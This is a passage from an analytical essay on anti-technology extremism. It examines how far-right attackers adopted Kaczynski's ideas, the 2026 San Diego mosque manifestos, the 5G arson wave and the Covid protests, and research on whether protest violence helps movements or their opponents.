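It is hard to tell how common either view was. Christ found 17,214 results for "Kaczynski" in archives of the board's politics section, but gives no total for comparison, and a search counts jokes and insults along with praise. Molloy chose channels already affiliated with ecofascists, so his study can show what ecofascists admire but not how many there are or what they believed before. Neither study followed people over time, so neither shows whether most of them were neo-Nazis who discovered Kaczynski later or whether many began as his readers and became racists. The second would be a much more serious form of capture, because the anti-technology movement would have lost people to the far right.

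The attackers' choice of targets suggests that Kaczynski influenced what they read more than what they did. Christ observed in 2021 that self-described ecofascists attacked the same kinds of people and places as other right-wing terrorists, rather than pipelines or dams. One exception was the Green Brigade, a short-lived group linked to the neo-Nazi network The Base, which was responsible for arson at a Swedish mink farm in 2020. Neo-Nazis have also plotted against electricity grids, but usually because they hope a blackout will start a race war, a motive that does not require opposition to technology.

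In May 2022 a white supremacist killed ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. Like Breivik, he used Kaczynski's criticisms of leftists. He took his passages on the environment, including the complaint that immigration harms nature, from the manifesto of the man who murdered 51 people at mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019. Both texts could have supplied a case against industrial society, but he did not use them to make one.

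### The San Diego mosque attack

On 18 May 2026 two teenagers, aged 18 and 17, killed three people at the Islamic Center of San Diego and then died by suicide. They left a document containing a manifesto by each of them, in which they called themselves the "Sons of Tarrant", after the Christchurch killer. Four days later, Abrams's *In the Worldview of the San Diego Mosque Shooters* argued that an anti-technology ideology had helped drive them and that others were overlooking it.

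The 17-year-old's writing is the better evidence for this. He called himself a "Christian Ecofascist Accelerationist", named Kaczynski as an inspiration, and wrote a section on "the Industrial Complex", in which he described sabotaging it as the "first step" towards freeing mankind. Molloy found much the same mixture of ideas on Telegram.

The 18-year-old provides much less evidence. He gave Kaczynski an "honorable mention" and recommended the manifesto as a "good read" along with *Mein Kampf*. He complained that Vice President J. D. Vance was too close to the head of the data company Palantir, and that this might lead to a surveillance state. He also used the phrase "AI slop", which Abrams counts as a possible sign of anti-technology feeling. But as she points out, "slop" was Merriam-Webster's word of the year for 2025, so a teenager's use of it is weak evidence. Many people who support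 equal rights for Muslims also dislike Palantir, so his complaint about the company isn't specific to the far right.

Far more of the material is racist. *San Diego Mosque Shooters' Apparent Manifestos Reveal Anti-Muslim Extremism*, by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that monitors antisemitism, examines both texts. After his introduction, the 18-year-old spent eight pages presenting Jews as "the universal enemy", and both attackers blamed Jews for every problem in the world. They called Muslims invaders and wrote of exterminating them. Between them they used the N-word at least 32 times. Both described themselves as incels, men who blame women for their lack of sexual partners, and the 18-year-old ranked women second only to Jews among the world's evils. The ADL sorted this material under seven headings, none of which is technology.

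The target is stronger evidence still. Hatred of Muslims was reason enough for two admirers of the Christchurch killer to attack a mosque, and their passages on industry gave them no reason to choose one. Abrams accepts that technology was not the main target. Her evidence supports the smaller claim that opposition to technology is now one of the ideas young neo-Nazis pick up along with the rest. The two took a name from Kaczynski, and one of them also took the belief that the industrial system must fall. They left out his rule that no other goal may compete with its destruction, and everything he had written against racism.

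Manifestos like these are also unreliable guides to how an attacker came to violence, because he writes them for an audience. Rai (2026), in *San Diego mosque shooting highlights new generation of neo-Nazi accelerationism*, compared the manifestos with the attackers' other online activity. He agrees that white supremacy was their main motive, but found that they had been more involved in online fan communities for mass murderers than the manifestos alone suggest, and that both were intensely attached to fictional characters. One of them put a video game character first in his list of inspirations. Kaczynski's place on such a list is therefore weak evidence of where a movement is heading.

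Rai also found that established neo-Nazi networks no longer control who admires them. A forum for older accelerationists had apparently banned one of the attackers, and the networks generally regard newcomers like these as immature and embarrassing, but the newcomers still admire them. Kaczynski similarly could not stop people he rejected from admiring him.

### Kaczynski's rules against capture

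Kaczynski had thought a lot about how movements are captured, partly because he wanted to take over other people's. In an undated essay he advised Earth First! to give half of its journal to subjects such as genetic engineering and computers. Fleming reads this as an attempt to turn the group from protecting wilderness to fighting technology. In 2016 Kaczynski wrote that one possible reason to work with a radical environmentalist group was to take it over.

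Kaczynski feared that the left would take over an anti-technology movement. In his 1995 manifesto, he argued that leftists need to rebel and to belong, so they join movements that did not start on the left in large numbers and replace the original goals with their own. He thought they would keep technology if they ever won power, just as the Bolsheviks opposed the secret police only until they had their own. He concluded that an anti-technology movement must refuse all collaboration with leftists. But he admitted that he could not clearly define a leftist, and told readers to use their own judgement.

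Kaczynski devoted 18 numbered paragraphs to this danger but mentioned a Nazi only once in them, as an example of a fanatic who is presumably very different from a left-wing one. He thought a revolution might need fanatics and admitted that he did not know how to handle them. He said only that a fanatic would not be a safe recruit unless destroying technology was his sole concern. That test would exclude Nazis as surely as socialists, but only if someone applied it.

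In *Anti-Tech Revolution* (2016), Kaczynski turned the warning into a general rule that a radical movement should find ways to keep out "unsuitable persons", because its goal tends to blur as people with other motives join. His example was again Earth First!, where he blamed Judi Bari and others for bringing in social causes. He also wrote that an illegal movement would probably put off "cranks and do-gooders" but might attract people who valued danger, conspiracy or violence for their own sake. That description fits many of his later admirers better than his descriptions of leftists do.

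Kaczynski rejected the far right more directly as its interest in him grew. He had already called Nazism a "kook ideology", and believed that Hitler had appropriated the revolutionary potential of an "anti-civilization current" in German society. In a 2018 letter he wrote that nationalism and ethno-nationalism were goals "only of fools". In a 2020 essay, "Ecofascism: An Aberrant Branch of Leftism", he accused ecofascists and ordinary leftists alike of being fixated on race, and urged the anti-technology movement to promote racial and cultural blending. ICCT points out that he supported this blending as revolutionary strategy, though in the 2018 letter he also opposed any idea of racial superiority.

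Kaczynski's efforts to keep the far right away had very little effect. ICCT was still describing him as an ecofascist icon two years after the essay, and the San Diego attackers were citing him four years after that. He had readers but no organisation that could enforce his rules for excluding people. The passages that Breivik and the Buffalo attacker copied were the ones he had written to keep leftists out.

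If the original manifesto had attacked racists at the same length as leftists, it might have put a few people off, but Breivik would have cut the passage. The rules may have had more effect on people who treat Kaczynski as an authority on strategy rather than as a symbol. Critics of his French followers in Anti-Tech Resistance have so far found no tie between the group and the far right. But this is only one group, and it may have avoided nationalists for reasons unrelated to him.

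### Anarchists who kept their own version

Some anti-technology writing remained anarchist even as the far right adopted Kaczynski. The zine *325*, which began in 2003, publishes news and theory for insurrectionary anarchists, including militants' claims of responsibility for attacks. Dutch police seized the server that hosted it in 2020, but a new 76-page issue appeared in March 2025. *Back to Basics* (Lubrano, 2025), a study of that issue, finds that the zine treats AI as the most visible part of a machine that enslaves everyone.

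*325* draws a good deal on Kaczynski. Earlier issues presented him as a forerunner of the anarchists' own struggle. The new issue distinguishes tools that a small community can make and use by itself from technology that depends on large organisations, a distinction Lubrano traces to him. One contributor uses it to defend 3D-printed guns. Kaczynski would probably have rejected that defence, since he had argued that local craftsmen could not build even a refrigerator without factory-made parts, and the same is surely true of a 3D printer.

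But *325* combines Kaczynski's ideas with anarchist ones, describing the technological system as patriarchal and criticising what it calls data colonialism. Kaczynski would have dismissed both complaints as leftist distractions. A neo-Nazi would find them just as unwelcome, which makes the zine hard for the far right to reuse without heavy cutting. Kaczynski thought such extra goals would ruin a movement, but here they may have helped to protect it from the far right.

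Anarchists also tried to separate themselves from ITS. *Not Our Comrades* (Campbell, 2017) recounts that after Campbell's first article condemning the group, insurrectionary anarchists in Britain, Indonesia and Mexico condemned it too. They objected that ITS killed, or claimed to kill, at random, though they had no general objection to sabotage. ITS responded by threatening to murder Campbell. It also claimed responsibility for a bomb left outside an anarchist space at a university in Mexico City in December 2016.

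The condemnations were clear, but not everyone heeded them. Several American anarchist websites, podcasts and publishers went on distributing or discussing ITS's texts, and one site reposted the death threat until readers objected. Those who ran the servers came closest to enforcing the condemnations. Noblogs, a blogging service, had removed the ITS page in 2016, and the group complained of censorship. In a movement that exists mainly through its texts, the people who host and print them have part of the role that Hunt's co-editors had.

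Lubrano reports no ethnic politics in *325*, but he notes that one writer claims the technological elite "are already drinking the blood of their own children" to escape death. The claim closely resembles QAnon, an American conspiracy theory, followed mostly on the right, about a secret ring of powerful child abusers. Lubrano calls such traces of conspiracy theory subtle and less developed than those on the far right. They suggest that a story about a hidden enemy can enter left-wing writing about machines without Kaczynski's admirers coming with it.

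## How blame for technology turns into conspiracy belief

Kaczynski blamed a system that nobody controls. Many people who have just lost a job or a benefit to a machine would rather know who did it, and a conspiracy theory gives them a secret group that meant to cause the harm. People on the left believe such theories too, but the theories matter for far-right capture because the far right already blames hidden enemies, most often Jews.

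### The accountability gap

A refused benefit claim shows how an accountability gap, where nobody plainly decided to do the harm, could lead to conspiracy belief. Suppose a woman applies for disability benefit and is turned down. A contractor wrote the software that scored her claim and trained it on the agency's old decisions. A manager who has since left chose the score below which claims fail. A caseworker saw her low score and approved the refusal along with forty others that morning. All three could defend themselves truthfully, because the contractor only supplied a tool, the manager never heard of her, and the caseworker followed the score.

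If she can appeal to someone who will explain the decision and correct it, the matter may end there. Otherwise, she may turn on whoever or whatever she can see, such as the caseworker, the head of the software company, or the building that houses the servers. The caseworker had little control over the result, and the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that takes the impact. Or she may conclude that somebody planned the whole thing and is hiding.

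Blaming the company's chief executive might be unfair, but he is a real person, and she could find out what he did. If she blames a hidden group instead, she adds a claim about intent that nothing in her case supports, and she may then take the lack of evidence as proof that the group hides well.

This is only a theory, and its author admits the obvious difficulty that hundreds of millions of people have grievances of this kind, while only a handful have allegedly attacked anyone over AI. He replies that grievance is necessary for such violence but not sufficient. The German master artisans suggest another difficulty, because they could see which factories were underselling them and many still blamed Jews. Clear responsibility may make conspiracy belief less tempting, but it doesn't prevent it.

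### The mast fires of 2020

In the spring of 2020 a theory spread that 5G, the new generation of mobile networks, was causing Covid-19. *How a 5G Coronavirus Conspiracy Theory Fueled Arson and Harassment in Britain* (Satariano and Alba, 2020) reported more than 30 acts of arson and vandalism against masts and other equipment in the first days of April, and about 80 other incidents in which people harassed telecom technicians. According to The Herald, by late May the industry's trade body had recorded 87 arson incidents, and attackers had hit roughly 90 masts.

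Many of the attacks meant for 5G masts hit other masts. Vodafone told Trusted Reviews that only five of the 24 masts it had seen attacked by 21 April were 5G.

There were fires abroad too. *COVID-19 and 5G conspiracy theories*, a long-term study of the rumour, lists press reports of mast fires in six Dutch towns and cities between 4 and 10 April. But it also lists a suspected arson in Bonn on 2 January, when hardly anyone outside Wuhan had heard of the virus, so at least one fire must have had a cause other than the rumour.

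*Corona? 5G? or both?* traced the spread on Facebook of the theory linking 5G to the coronavirus. In Poland, an article from a conspiracy site circulated among small pages and groups from 16 March, then reached much larger ones as the lockdown tightened. Nine of these, with at least 3.7 million followers in total, eventually shared it. From 30 March, a long post circulated, especially in southern Africa, claiming that companies were installing 5G everywhere under cover of a "fake" lockdown. It said that the technology had to be destroyed and that "fire destroys all". Evangelists and celebrities also spread the theory in those weeks.

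The theory also drew attention that may have helped campaigners who didn't believe it. *COVID-19, 5G conspiracies and infrastructural futures* finds that many people who had opposed 5G on health grounds before the pandemic doubted that it could spread the virus. Their protests still increased, and in late April about 100 people gathered in Mullumbimby, a town in New South Wales, to stop an installation.

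Jolley and Paterson (2020), in *Pylons ablaze*, surveyed 601 British residents on 10 April, while the fires were still going on. Participants said how strongly they believed the 5G theory, then read a short news report about the fires and rated from 1 to 7 how justified the fires were. The average was 1.93 for belief and 1.72 for justification, so most people were far from approving. But belief and justification were fairly closely correlated (0.53). Belief was also correlated, less strongly, with willingness to do something similar (0.31).

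Jolley and Paterson proposed anger as the link, on the reasoning that people who think someone is deliberately harming them get angry, and angry people are readier to accept violence. Their own figures leave anger very little to explain. After they allowed for age, sex, education, experience of Covid and a general tendency to believe in conspiracies, each extra point of belief went with 0.44 extra points of justification. That total divides as

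0.44 = 0.43 + 0.01

where only the 0.01 runs through anger. They had asked how angry people felt at that moment, and a question about anger at phone companies might have found more.

In the same survey, people who believed the 5G theory were hardly more likely than others to approve of violence in general (the correlation was 0.03). They seem to have supported burning masts because they thought the masts were killing people. The survey took place on a single day, so it can't establish that the belief came before the support for sabotage. Its analysis also included no measure of left or right politics, and the counts of fires don't identify the arsonists' politics. The 5G case shows that a false belief about a technology can accompany support for sabotage, but it provides little evidence about capture by the far right.

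### The Covid protests in Germany and Switzerland

Researchers know much more about the politics of the people who protested against Covid restrictions in the German-speaking countries. Their main network called itself Querdenken, roughly "lateral thinking". Many of the protesters feared vaccines, but they weren't an anti-technology movement. They organised through their phones, and their best-known leader, Michael Ballweg, was a software entrepreneur who had developed an app for tracking children. Still, they distrusted large companies, governments and experts, the same combination that worries people about opposition to AI.

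For Nachtwey, Schäfer and Frei (2020), in *Politische Soziologie der Corona-Proteste*, sociologists at the University of Basel posted a questionnaire in open groups on the messaging service Telegram between 18 and 24 November 2020. It drew 1,152 responses. The German part of the sample, 622 people, gave these answers about past and future votes:

| Party | Voted for at the last federal election (2017) | Would vote for in November 2020 |
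|---|---|---|
| Greens | 23% | 1% |
| The Left | 18% | 5% |
| AfD | 15% | 27% |
| Christian Democrats | 10% | 1% |
| Free Democrats (liberal) | 7% | 6% |
| Social Democrats | 6% | 0% |
| Other | 21% | 61% (including no party) |

In the 2017 election, the Greens won 8.9% of the vote and the AfD 12.6%, so people in the movement had been much more likely than voters overall to choose the Greens and only slightly more likely to choose the AfD. Nachtwey and colleagues concluded that the movement came more from the left but was moving to the right.

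Far more people moved to small parties or to none than to the AfD. The AfD gained 12 points, while the Greens and the Left together lost 35. Die Basis, a new party that had grown out of the protests, was the choice of 18%. In Switzerland, where the sample was much smaller, support for the right-wing populist Swiss People's Party rose from 33% to 43%.

This survey has a serious selection problem, because anyone who saw the link could choose whether to answer. Moderators and bots blocked the researchers in some of the larger groups, and members of other groups warned people not to take part. The researchers suspected that the most distrustful people had stayed away and that those who wanted the movement to look good had been keen to answer. *Typen des Querdenkertums*, a later paper by Nachtwey, Truffer and Frei, adds that the sample included very few far-right people, partly because they rarely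 talk to academics. The movement may therefore have been further to the right than the table suggests.

Most respondents were not especially hostile to foreigners or Muslims, and they played down Nazi crimes less often than the general population did. But a majority regarded the AfD as a normal party and thought people were making too much fuss about imperial flags at the demonstrations. Nearly 30%, an unusually high share, declined to say whether Jews have too much influence on politics, and the researchers thought some of them might be hiding a prejudice.

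The later paper sorted the answers into three patterns of thought, which could overlap. Among the Germans, 87% showed the conspiracy pattern, 51.6% the esoteric one (alternative medicine, spirituality, a return to nature) and 3.4% the far-right one. Conspiracy belief was therefore widespread in a group where few people openly held far-right views. The researchers also interviewed 45 protesters and described two main types. One consisted mostly of middle-aged men, often engineers or programmers, who blamed people such as Bill Gates for the pandemic. Many of these men said they had once sympathised with the Greens and now leaned towards the AfD.

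### Diagonalism

In Boston Review in early 2021, William Callison and Quinn Slobodian named this kind of politics "diagonalism", after the German *quer*, which can mean "diagonal". Diagonalists reject the labels of left and right but generally drift towards far-right beliefs. They distrust parliaments and parties, and the most extreme believe that all power is conspiracy. They also combine talk of holism or spirituality with a fierce defence of individual liberty.

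Callison and Slobodian think shared enemies, much more than shared goals, hold together people with opposing politics. An opponent of capitalism and a libertarian can't agree on an economic policy, but they can both appear on a video channel that attacks the government, banks, drug companies and "Big Tech". Nobody has to change their doctrine to join such an alliance, but it puts former Green voters in the same audience as people who want to tell them about a supposed Jewish plot.

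Diagonalists were angry at technology companies partly because they depended on them. When YouTube deleted their channels, they lost their viewers and often their income, and took the deletion as further proof of a plot. Most moved to other platforms, which makes them unlikely to join a campaign to dismantle the technological system, although they might well join one against a particular company.

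Callison and Slobodian also warn against dismissing a movement as a "conspiracy theory" too early, since this can make martyrs of its members. The warning applies to AI because technology companies do lobby governments and keep secrets, and people who point this out with evidence are critics. Their criticism becomes conspiracy belief when no possible evidence would change their minds about who is responsible.

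### Moved to the right, or already on the way?

The Basel survey compares each person's past vote with their present intention, so it shows whether their voting preference changed but not when. Someone who voted Green in 2017 might have given up on the party in 2018 and, because of that, joined a Telegram group in 2020.

Hunger, Hutter and Kanol (2023), in *The mobilisation potential of anti-containment protests in Germany*, studied the wider population using 16 survey waves between June 2020 and April 2021, with about 13,000 respondents. One in five sympathised with the protesters, and around 60% of these sympathisers were ready to take part. Sympathy was more common among people who distrusted politics and among those with far-right views. In a shorter account, *How ideological polarisation drives protest against Covid containment measures*, they report that political attitudes also explained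 who would go from sympathising to protesting, while having free time and few obligations did not.

According to a summary from the research news service idw, an average of a quarter of the sympathisers would have voted for the AfD, and nearly 35% for none of the parties in parliament. The group also shifted to the right from the summer of 2020. Each survey wave questioned different people, so the shift could mean either that individuals changed their views or that left-wing sympathisers lost interest and left the group.

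Parents, artists and restaurant owners were prominent in the first protests of April 2020, but by the summer Querdenken and the radical right had become more important. On 29 August, several hundred people, many with extreme-right symbols, tried to force their way into the parliament building. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Democratic Corrosion at the Heart of Europe* (2024) describes the protests and their Telegram channels as places where middle-class Germans came into contact with anti-democratic groups that wanted to recruit them.

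The AfD stood to gain from the pandemic protests, but its vote fell from 12.6% in 2017 to 10.3% in 2021, and Die Basis won about 1.4%. One reason may be that the AfD's supporters disagreed about the restrictions. The party had called for tougher ones at the start of the pandemic. Local evidence also suggests that the protests were not simply an extension of the AfD. Reuband (2025), in *Soziale und politische Rahmenbedingungen des lokalen Corona-Protests*, found that in Saxony the AfD's share of the local vote had no influence on the protests, which depended mainly on a town's size and its role as a regional centre. However, Saxony is one of the party's strongholds, so AfD support may have varied too little between towns to detect an effect.

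The protests probably did more to bring together people who already distrusted the state than to turn contented Green voters into nationalists. A far-right video site had been using the name Querdenken since the early 2010s, and the esoteric protesters often came from an alternative scene that had rejected conventional medicine for years. But some people do seem to have moved in a nationalist direction, including the engineers and programmers in the interviews, and meeting the far right every week probably contributed. To know how many moved, researchers would need to have followed the same people since before the pandemic.

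Nachtwey and colleagues report that the alliance shrank once governments lifted the strictest measures. The esoteric protesters appeared to withdraw, while the far right tried to organise some of those who remained. The researchers think the contacts could revive over another issue, such as limits on travel and consumption to cut carbon emissions. AI could presumably be another such issue.

### Conspiracy beliefs about AI

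Opponents of AI have less need to invent harms than opponents of 5G did. Some workers have lost jobs, and data centres use a lot of electricity and water. According to Gallup figures in The Soufan Center's *As Data Centers Proliferate, Anti-AI Resistance Has the Potential to Turn Violent* (2025), 61% of Americans think AI will destroy more jobs than it creates, which people can think without believing in a conspiracy. But people can still give false explanations for real harms. The theorist of the accountability gap suggests that antisemites could exploit anger at the wealth of AI companies by pointing out that several of their leaders are Jewish and presenting this as evidence of a conspiracy.

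There are a few signs of conspiracy thinking at the violent fringe. The older San Diego attacker complained about Palantir in an antisemitic manifesto, and *325* carried a claim about an elite that drinks its children's blood. GNET warned in November 2026 that violent extremists of other kinds could use social media to co-opt grievances about AI. These examples and GNET's warning are poor evidence of what ordinary critics believe.

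The Soufan Center comes closer to describing a wider group. Its analysts read online comments about new data centres and found that threats of sabotage had multiplied over the previous year. The threats came from people with various ideologies. One of the most common themes was that people should destroy data centres before the centres destroyed their livelihoods. Commenters often named chief executives, especially Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, and mentioned their wealth. This fits the accountability-gap theory's claim that blame moves to visible people. It gives much less support to the part about hidden groups, because these executives are public figures.

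The analysts don't say how many of the comments involved a conspiracy, and people who post threats are not typical of AI's critics. A useful survey would ask both a cross-section of critics and people who like AI about particular claims, such as whether a secret group is using AI to control the population. Without the second group, nobody could tell whether belief in these claims was related to opposition to AI.

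Hostility to visible people can even make it harder for the far right to recruit from a movement. In Memphis, opponents of a data centre built by Musk's company xAI objected to his politics as well as its pollution. One local group, Tigers Against Pollution, called the city's chamber of commerce and other backers of the project "fascist sympathizers".

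## Whether violence helps a movement or its opponents

The far right could gain from opposition to AI even if no opponents of AI join it. If a few militants burn buildings or shoot at people, voters may turn to politicians who promise order, and the government gets a reason to watch everyone who shares the militants' complaint.

Germany provides an extreme example. On 27 February 1933 Marinus van der Lubbe, a Dutch communist who hoped to rouse German workers, set fire to the parliament building in Berlin. Hitler had been chancellor for four weeks. His government blamed a communist conspiracy, though most historians think van der Lubbe acted alone. The next day President Hindenburg signed a decree suspending freedom of speech, the press and assembly. Police arrested thousands of Communists, and the Nazi vote rose from 33% the previous November to 44% on 5 March. The Nazis already ran the government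 and wanted a dictatorship, so they would probably have found another pretext without the fire. In a working democracy, more depends on how voters react.

### Riots and the vote of 1968

Omar Wasow, a political scientist, studied Black-led protests in the United States in the 1960s and early 1970s. He compared counties within 100 miles of a recent protest with similar counties further away. In a county that was 90% white, non-violent protest nearby raised the Democrats' share of the presidential vote by about 1.6 percentage points. Protest in which the protesters used violence lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points, depending on the data and the model.

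Wasow thinks protests reached voters mainly through newspapers and television, since few voters ever saw one in person. Marches tended to produce coverage of civil rights, and riots produced coverage of disorder. Polls changed in a similar way. The share of Americans who named civil rights as the country's most important problem rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% in mid-1963. By August 1967, about 41% named crime, riots and similar worries.

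Wasow looked most closely at the 137 violent protests that followed the murder of Martin Luther King in April 1968. Counties near a violent protest gave the Democratic candidate, Hubert Humphrey, 1.6 to 1.8 points less that November than other counties did. Riots don't break out at random, so Wasow also estimated their effect using rainfall, which keeps people indoors, much as Caprettini and Voth used clay soil. This method put Humphrey's loss at 5.6 to 7.9 points. Wasow then simulated the election 10,000 times without the riots, assuming that they had lowered Humphrey's share by about two points in the affected counties. Humphrey beat Richard Nixon in about 75% of the simulations.

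The rainfall estimate is the weakest part of Wasow's evidence. Mellon, in *Rain, rain, go away*, identified 194 other ways that weather might affect the outcomes measured in such studies. Wasow partly answers this objection by showing that rain earlier or later in April, when there were few riots, had no detectable relation to the vote. But the rainfall estimate is still three to five times the size of the simple one, which is a common warning sign with this method, so the two-point loss is the safer figure.

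A writer in Current Affairs (2020) objected instead to Wasow's framing, arguing that the questions researchers choose shape how people see the world. The objection is partly fair, though it doesn't make Wasow's estimate wrong. A study of how many votes the Democrats lost because of riots can make the rioters look responsible for Nixon's election, when white voters made their own choice.

The findings are harder to apply to AI. Wasow counted only protests with at least ten participants or ten arrests, so a lone man with a firebomb wouldn't have appeared in his data. He also measured the Democratic vote, and a vote Humphrey lost could have gone to Nixon, an ordinary conservative, or to George Wallace, a segregationist. Ryan Enos, another political scientist, warns in Stanford Social Innovation Review that the riots of the 1960s came near a peak of racial tension and were far more destructive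 than recent unrest.

Violence doesn't always help parties that promise to restore order. In England, voters near the Swing riots moved towards the Whigs, who were offering reform. Enos and two colleagues found that the 1992 Los Angeles riot increased local support for spending on schools. The reaction may depend on whether voters think the rioters have a reasonable complaint and whether a party offers to address it.

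Whether violence helps a movement or its opponents may also depend on which emotion it arouses. Wayne (2023) argues in *Terrified or Enraged?* that anger may matter more than fear in countries where terrorism is rare, although people usually assume that terrorism affects the public through fear. Angry people would presumably want punishment more than protection, which would help a politician who wanted to punish AI's critics.

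### Violent and non-violent campaigns

Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth published the best-known comparison of violent and non-violent campaigns in 2008. They examined 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to bring down a government, end an occupation or create a new state. Non-violent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. They attribute the difference mostly to the number of participants, because far more people will join a strike than a guerrilla band, and soldiers are less willing to fire on a crowd that might include their relatives.

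Critics mainly object that Stephan and Chenoweth labelled each campaign by its main method, so the first Palestinian intifada counts as non-violent although many participants threw stones. The later struggle against apartheid in South Africa also counts as non-violent, although the African National Congress had an armed wing. The sociologists Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley found that riots were associated with political liberalisation in 103 non-democratic countries between 1990 and 2004. If the critics are right, the 53% success rate is for unarmed mass movements, some of which used some violence, and the 26% rate is for armed ones. People also tend to take up arms where peaceful opposition has already failed, which would make violence look less effective than it is.

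Neither side's evidence applies easily to AI, because most campaigners against it want a law or a planning refusal from a government they can vote out. The point about numbers probably does apply, since a campaign that depends on votes and crowded public meetings has to avoid frightening people away.

### What radicals do to moderates

Most movements have both radicals and moderates, and widely disliked radicals can still help the moderates. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 participants. In the second experiment, everyone read about two climate groups. Depending on the version, the first group either held marches and teach-ins or damaged fossil-fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at their employees' cars. The description of the other group,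 which was moderate, was the same in every version.

Participants who read about the stone-throwers supported that group less and the moderates more. Average support for the moderates was 73.2 out of 100, compared with 69.3 when the first group was peaceful. An experiment on animal rights found an effect of about the same size. The researchers attributed the added support to the moderates seeming less extreme next to people throwing bottles. The first climate group's demands did not change how people saw the moderates, even when it wanted to end all use of fossil fuels within a year.

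*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports a larger experiment in France, in which a representative sample of 8,001 people were shown either no protest or one of four: a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. The more extreme the protest, the more it reduced support for the group, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil-fuel companies. Moderates did not benefit, although the sample should have been large enough to detect an effect as small as the one Simpson and colleagues found, which was about a seventh of a standard deviation.

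The results for disruption without much damage are more favourable. For *Just Stop Oil November 2022 Polling* (Ozden and Ostarek, 2023), the polling company YouGov surveyed a representative British sample before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil blockaded the M25, the motorway around London, for a week. Among 1,415 respondents, those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also came to support and identify more with Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. Studying a real campaign is a big advantage over studying a made-up one, but people weren't randomly assigned to hear about Just Stop Oil, so something else could have drawn their attention to both groups.

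Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) covers two experiments by Nylund and colleagues, with 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain. Participants read about either a peaceful rally or activists who blockaded a property and spray-painted it. The blockade and spray-painting reduced support for the activists. These experiments found no sign that the tactics harmed the wider climate cause, but the French experiment did find such harm.

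Attacks on people are harder to study this way. Throwing stones at a car is much less serious than firebombing somebody's house. In *The Radical Flank*, participants read a fake newspaper article about a movement that was peaceful, violent or mixed. In a British study of 485 people, about university catering, a violent wing increased support for the moderates. In an American study of 455 people, about fracking, it only reduced support for the radicals, and the size of the effects depended on whether participants already sympathised with the cause. A 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen, summarised in the University of Hamburg's *How (radical) protest affects publics*, concludes that radicals usually either help or harm moderates, and that harm seems more likely when violence is involved.

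A blockade may therefore help the moderates, while property damage could help or hurt them. Violence against people looks like a poor choice even when judged only by results. All of these studies concern animals, climate, fracking or canteen food, so applying them to AI takes some guesswork. They also measured support for activists and their causes, and a moderate group can lose supporters without any of them moving to the far right.

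Simpson and colleagues point out that their participants read about two separate groups, and that nobody tried to persuade them the groups were really one. This condition matters a great deal for AI, because if a movement's opponents can persuade people that its moderates and militants are the same, the benefit to moderates may disappear or turn into harm. German newspapers show how this can start. The Hamburg researchers found that coverage of Fridays for Future, which organised school strikes, usually dealt with its demands, while coverage of Last Generation, whose members glued themselves to roads, concentrated on extremism and crime. Right-wing populist outlets, however, treated both groups as criminal.

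### Fear of technology and support for violence

A 2026 study in *Terrorism and Political Violence*, cited by GNET, found a correlation between American adults' fear of technology and their support for political violence. That correlation can't show that a country growing more afraid of AI will see more attacks.

Most people who approve of violence in a survey are not planning any. *Views on Democracy and Political Violence in the United States in 2025* reports a survey of 8,248 people, of whom 35.6% thought violence was usually or always justified for at least one of 20 political aims. That was up from 32.3% a year earlier, but the share who were highly willing to commit violence themselves didn't change. According to PsyPost's *MAGA Republicans are more likely to justify political violence, study finds*, strong supporters of Donald Trump's movement were more likely than others to call violence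 justified, but were generally no more willing to take part in it.

The wording of the question also matters a lot. Maese and Ritter report in *Youth, Loneliness and Political Violence in the U.S.* that when Gallup asked whether it was ever OK to use violence for a political goal, only 16% said it sometimes was. That is less than half of the other figure, although "sometimes OK" sounds like a lower bar than "usually or always justified". The other survey asked about 20 aims, which gave people more chances to say yes.

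Fear of technologies such as AI and approval of violence may also have a common cause, such as distrust of most people and institutions. Maese and Ritter found more acceptance of violence among young adults and people who felt isolated. The UC Davis Centers for Violence Prevention's *Fear, Loathing, and Support for Political Violence in the United States* strongly links support for political violence to racism, antisemitism, hostile sexism and four other kinds of hatred.

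Even if fear did cause violence, attacks are so rare that fear would be nearly useless for predicting them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of 260 million American adults fear technology, and that ten of the twelve people who carry out an attack in a given year come from that half. Fearful people would then be five times as likely as others to attack, but only one in 13 million of them would do it. Police who watched everyone who was afraid would spend almost all their time on harmless people.

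Support for violence also changes over time. UC Davis Centers for Violence Prevention's *Political Violence* reports that between 2022 and 2023 it fell among 19.9% of respondents, rose among 14.2% and stayed the same among the rest. The Centers also found that support was lower nationwide in mid-2026, the year of the attacks on Altman's house and the Indianapolis councillor's home. If the public is turning against political violence in general, anyone who uses it against AI will probably have few admirers outside their own circle.

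### "Anti-tech extremism" as an official label

American police and intelligence agencies have begun to treat hostility to technology as a separate threat. In May 2026 WIRED obtained more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and fusion centres, which pass intelligence between federal and local police. *US law enforcement warns of "anti-tech extremism" as AI hatred grows* quotes the New York police department's intelligence bureau, which expected that disruption from AI over five years might fuel large protests that "devolve into civil unrest and anti-tech violent extremist activity". The FBI and Homeland Security do not use the term "anti-tech violent extremism" in any of their public guides to domestic extremism.

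The bureau also worried about "paranoid views regarding AI" spreading after the trial of the Zizians, a small group preoccupied with the danger of AI. Three of its members face murder charges. The phrase is a reasonable description of the Zizians' views, but many AI researchers and some AI companies also think advanced AI could be catastrophic, so an officer who looked for people with that belief would find many who are peaceful.

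The reports vary in quality. SOFX describes a Northern Virginia report that anti-government extremists had carried out "pre-operational planning" against data centres and other infrastructure, which police ought to investigate. A Western Pennsylvania centre said only that foreign states, criminals or extremists "may target" data centres, a warning general enough to apply to most large buildings. The FBI told WIRED that it investigates people who commit or intend to commit violence or other federal crimes, or who threaten national security.

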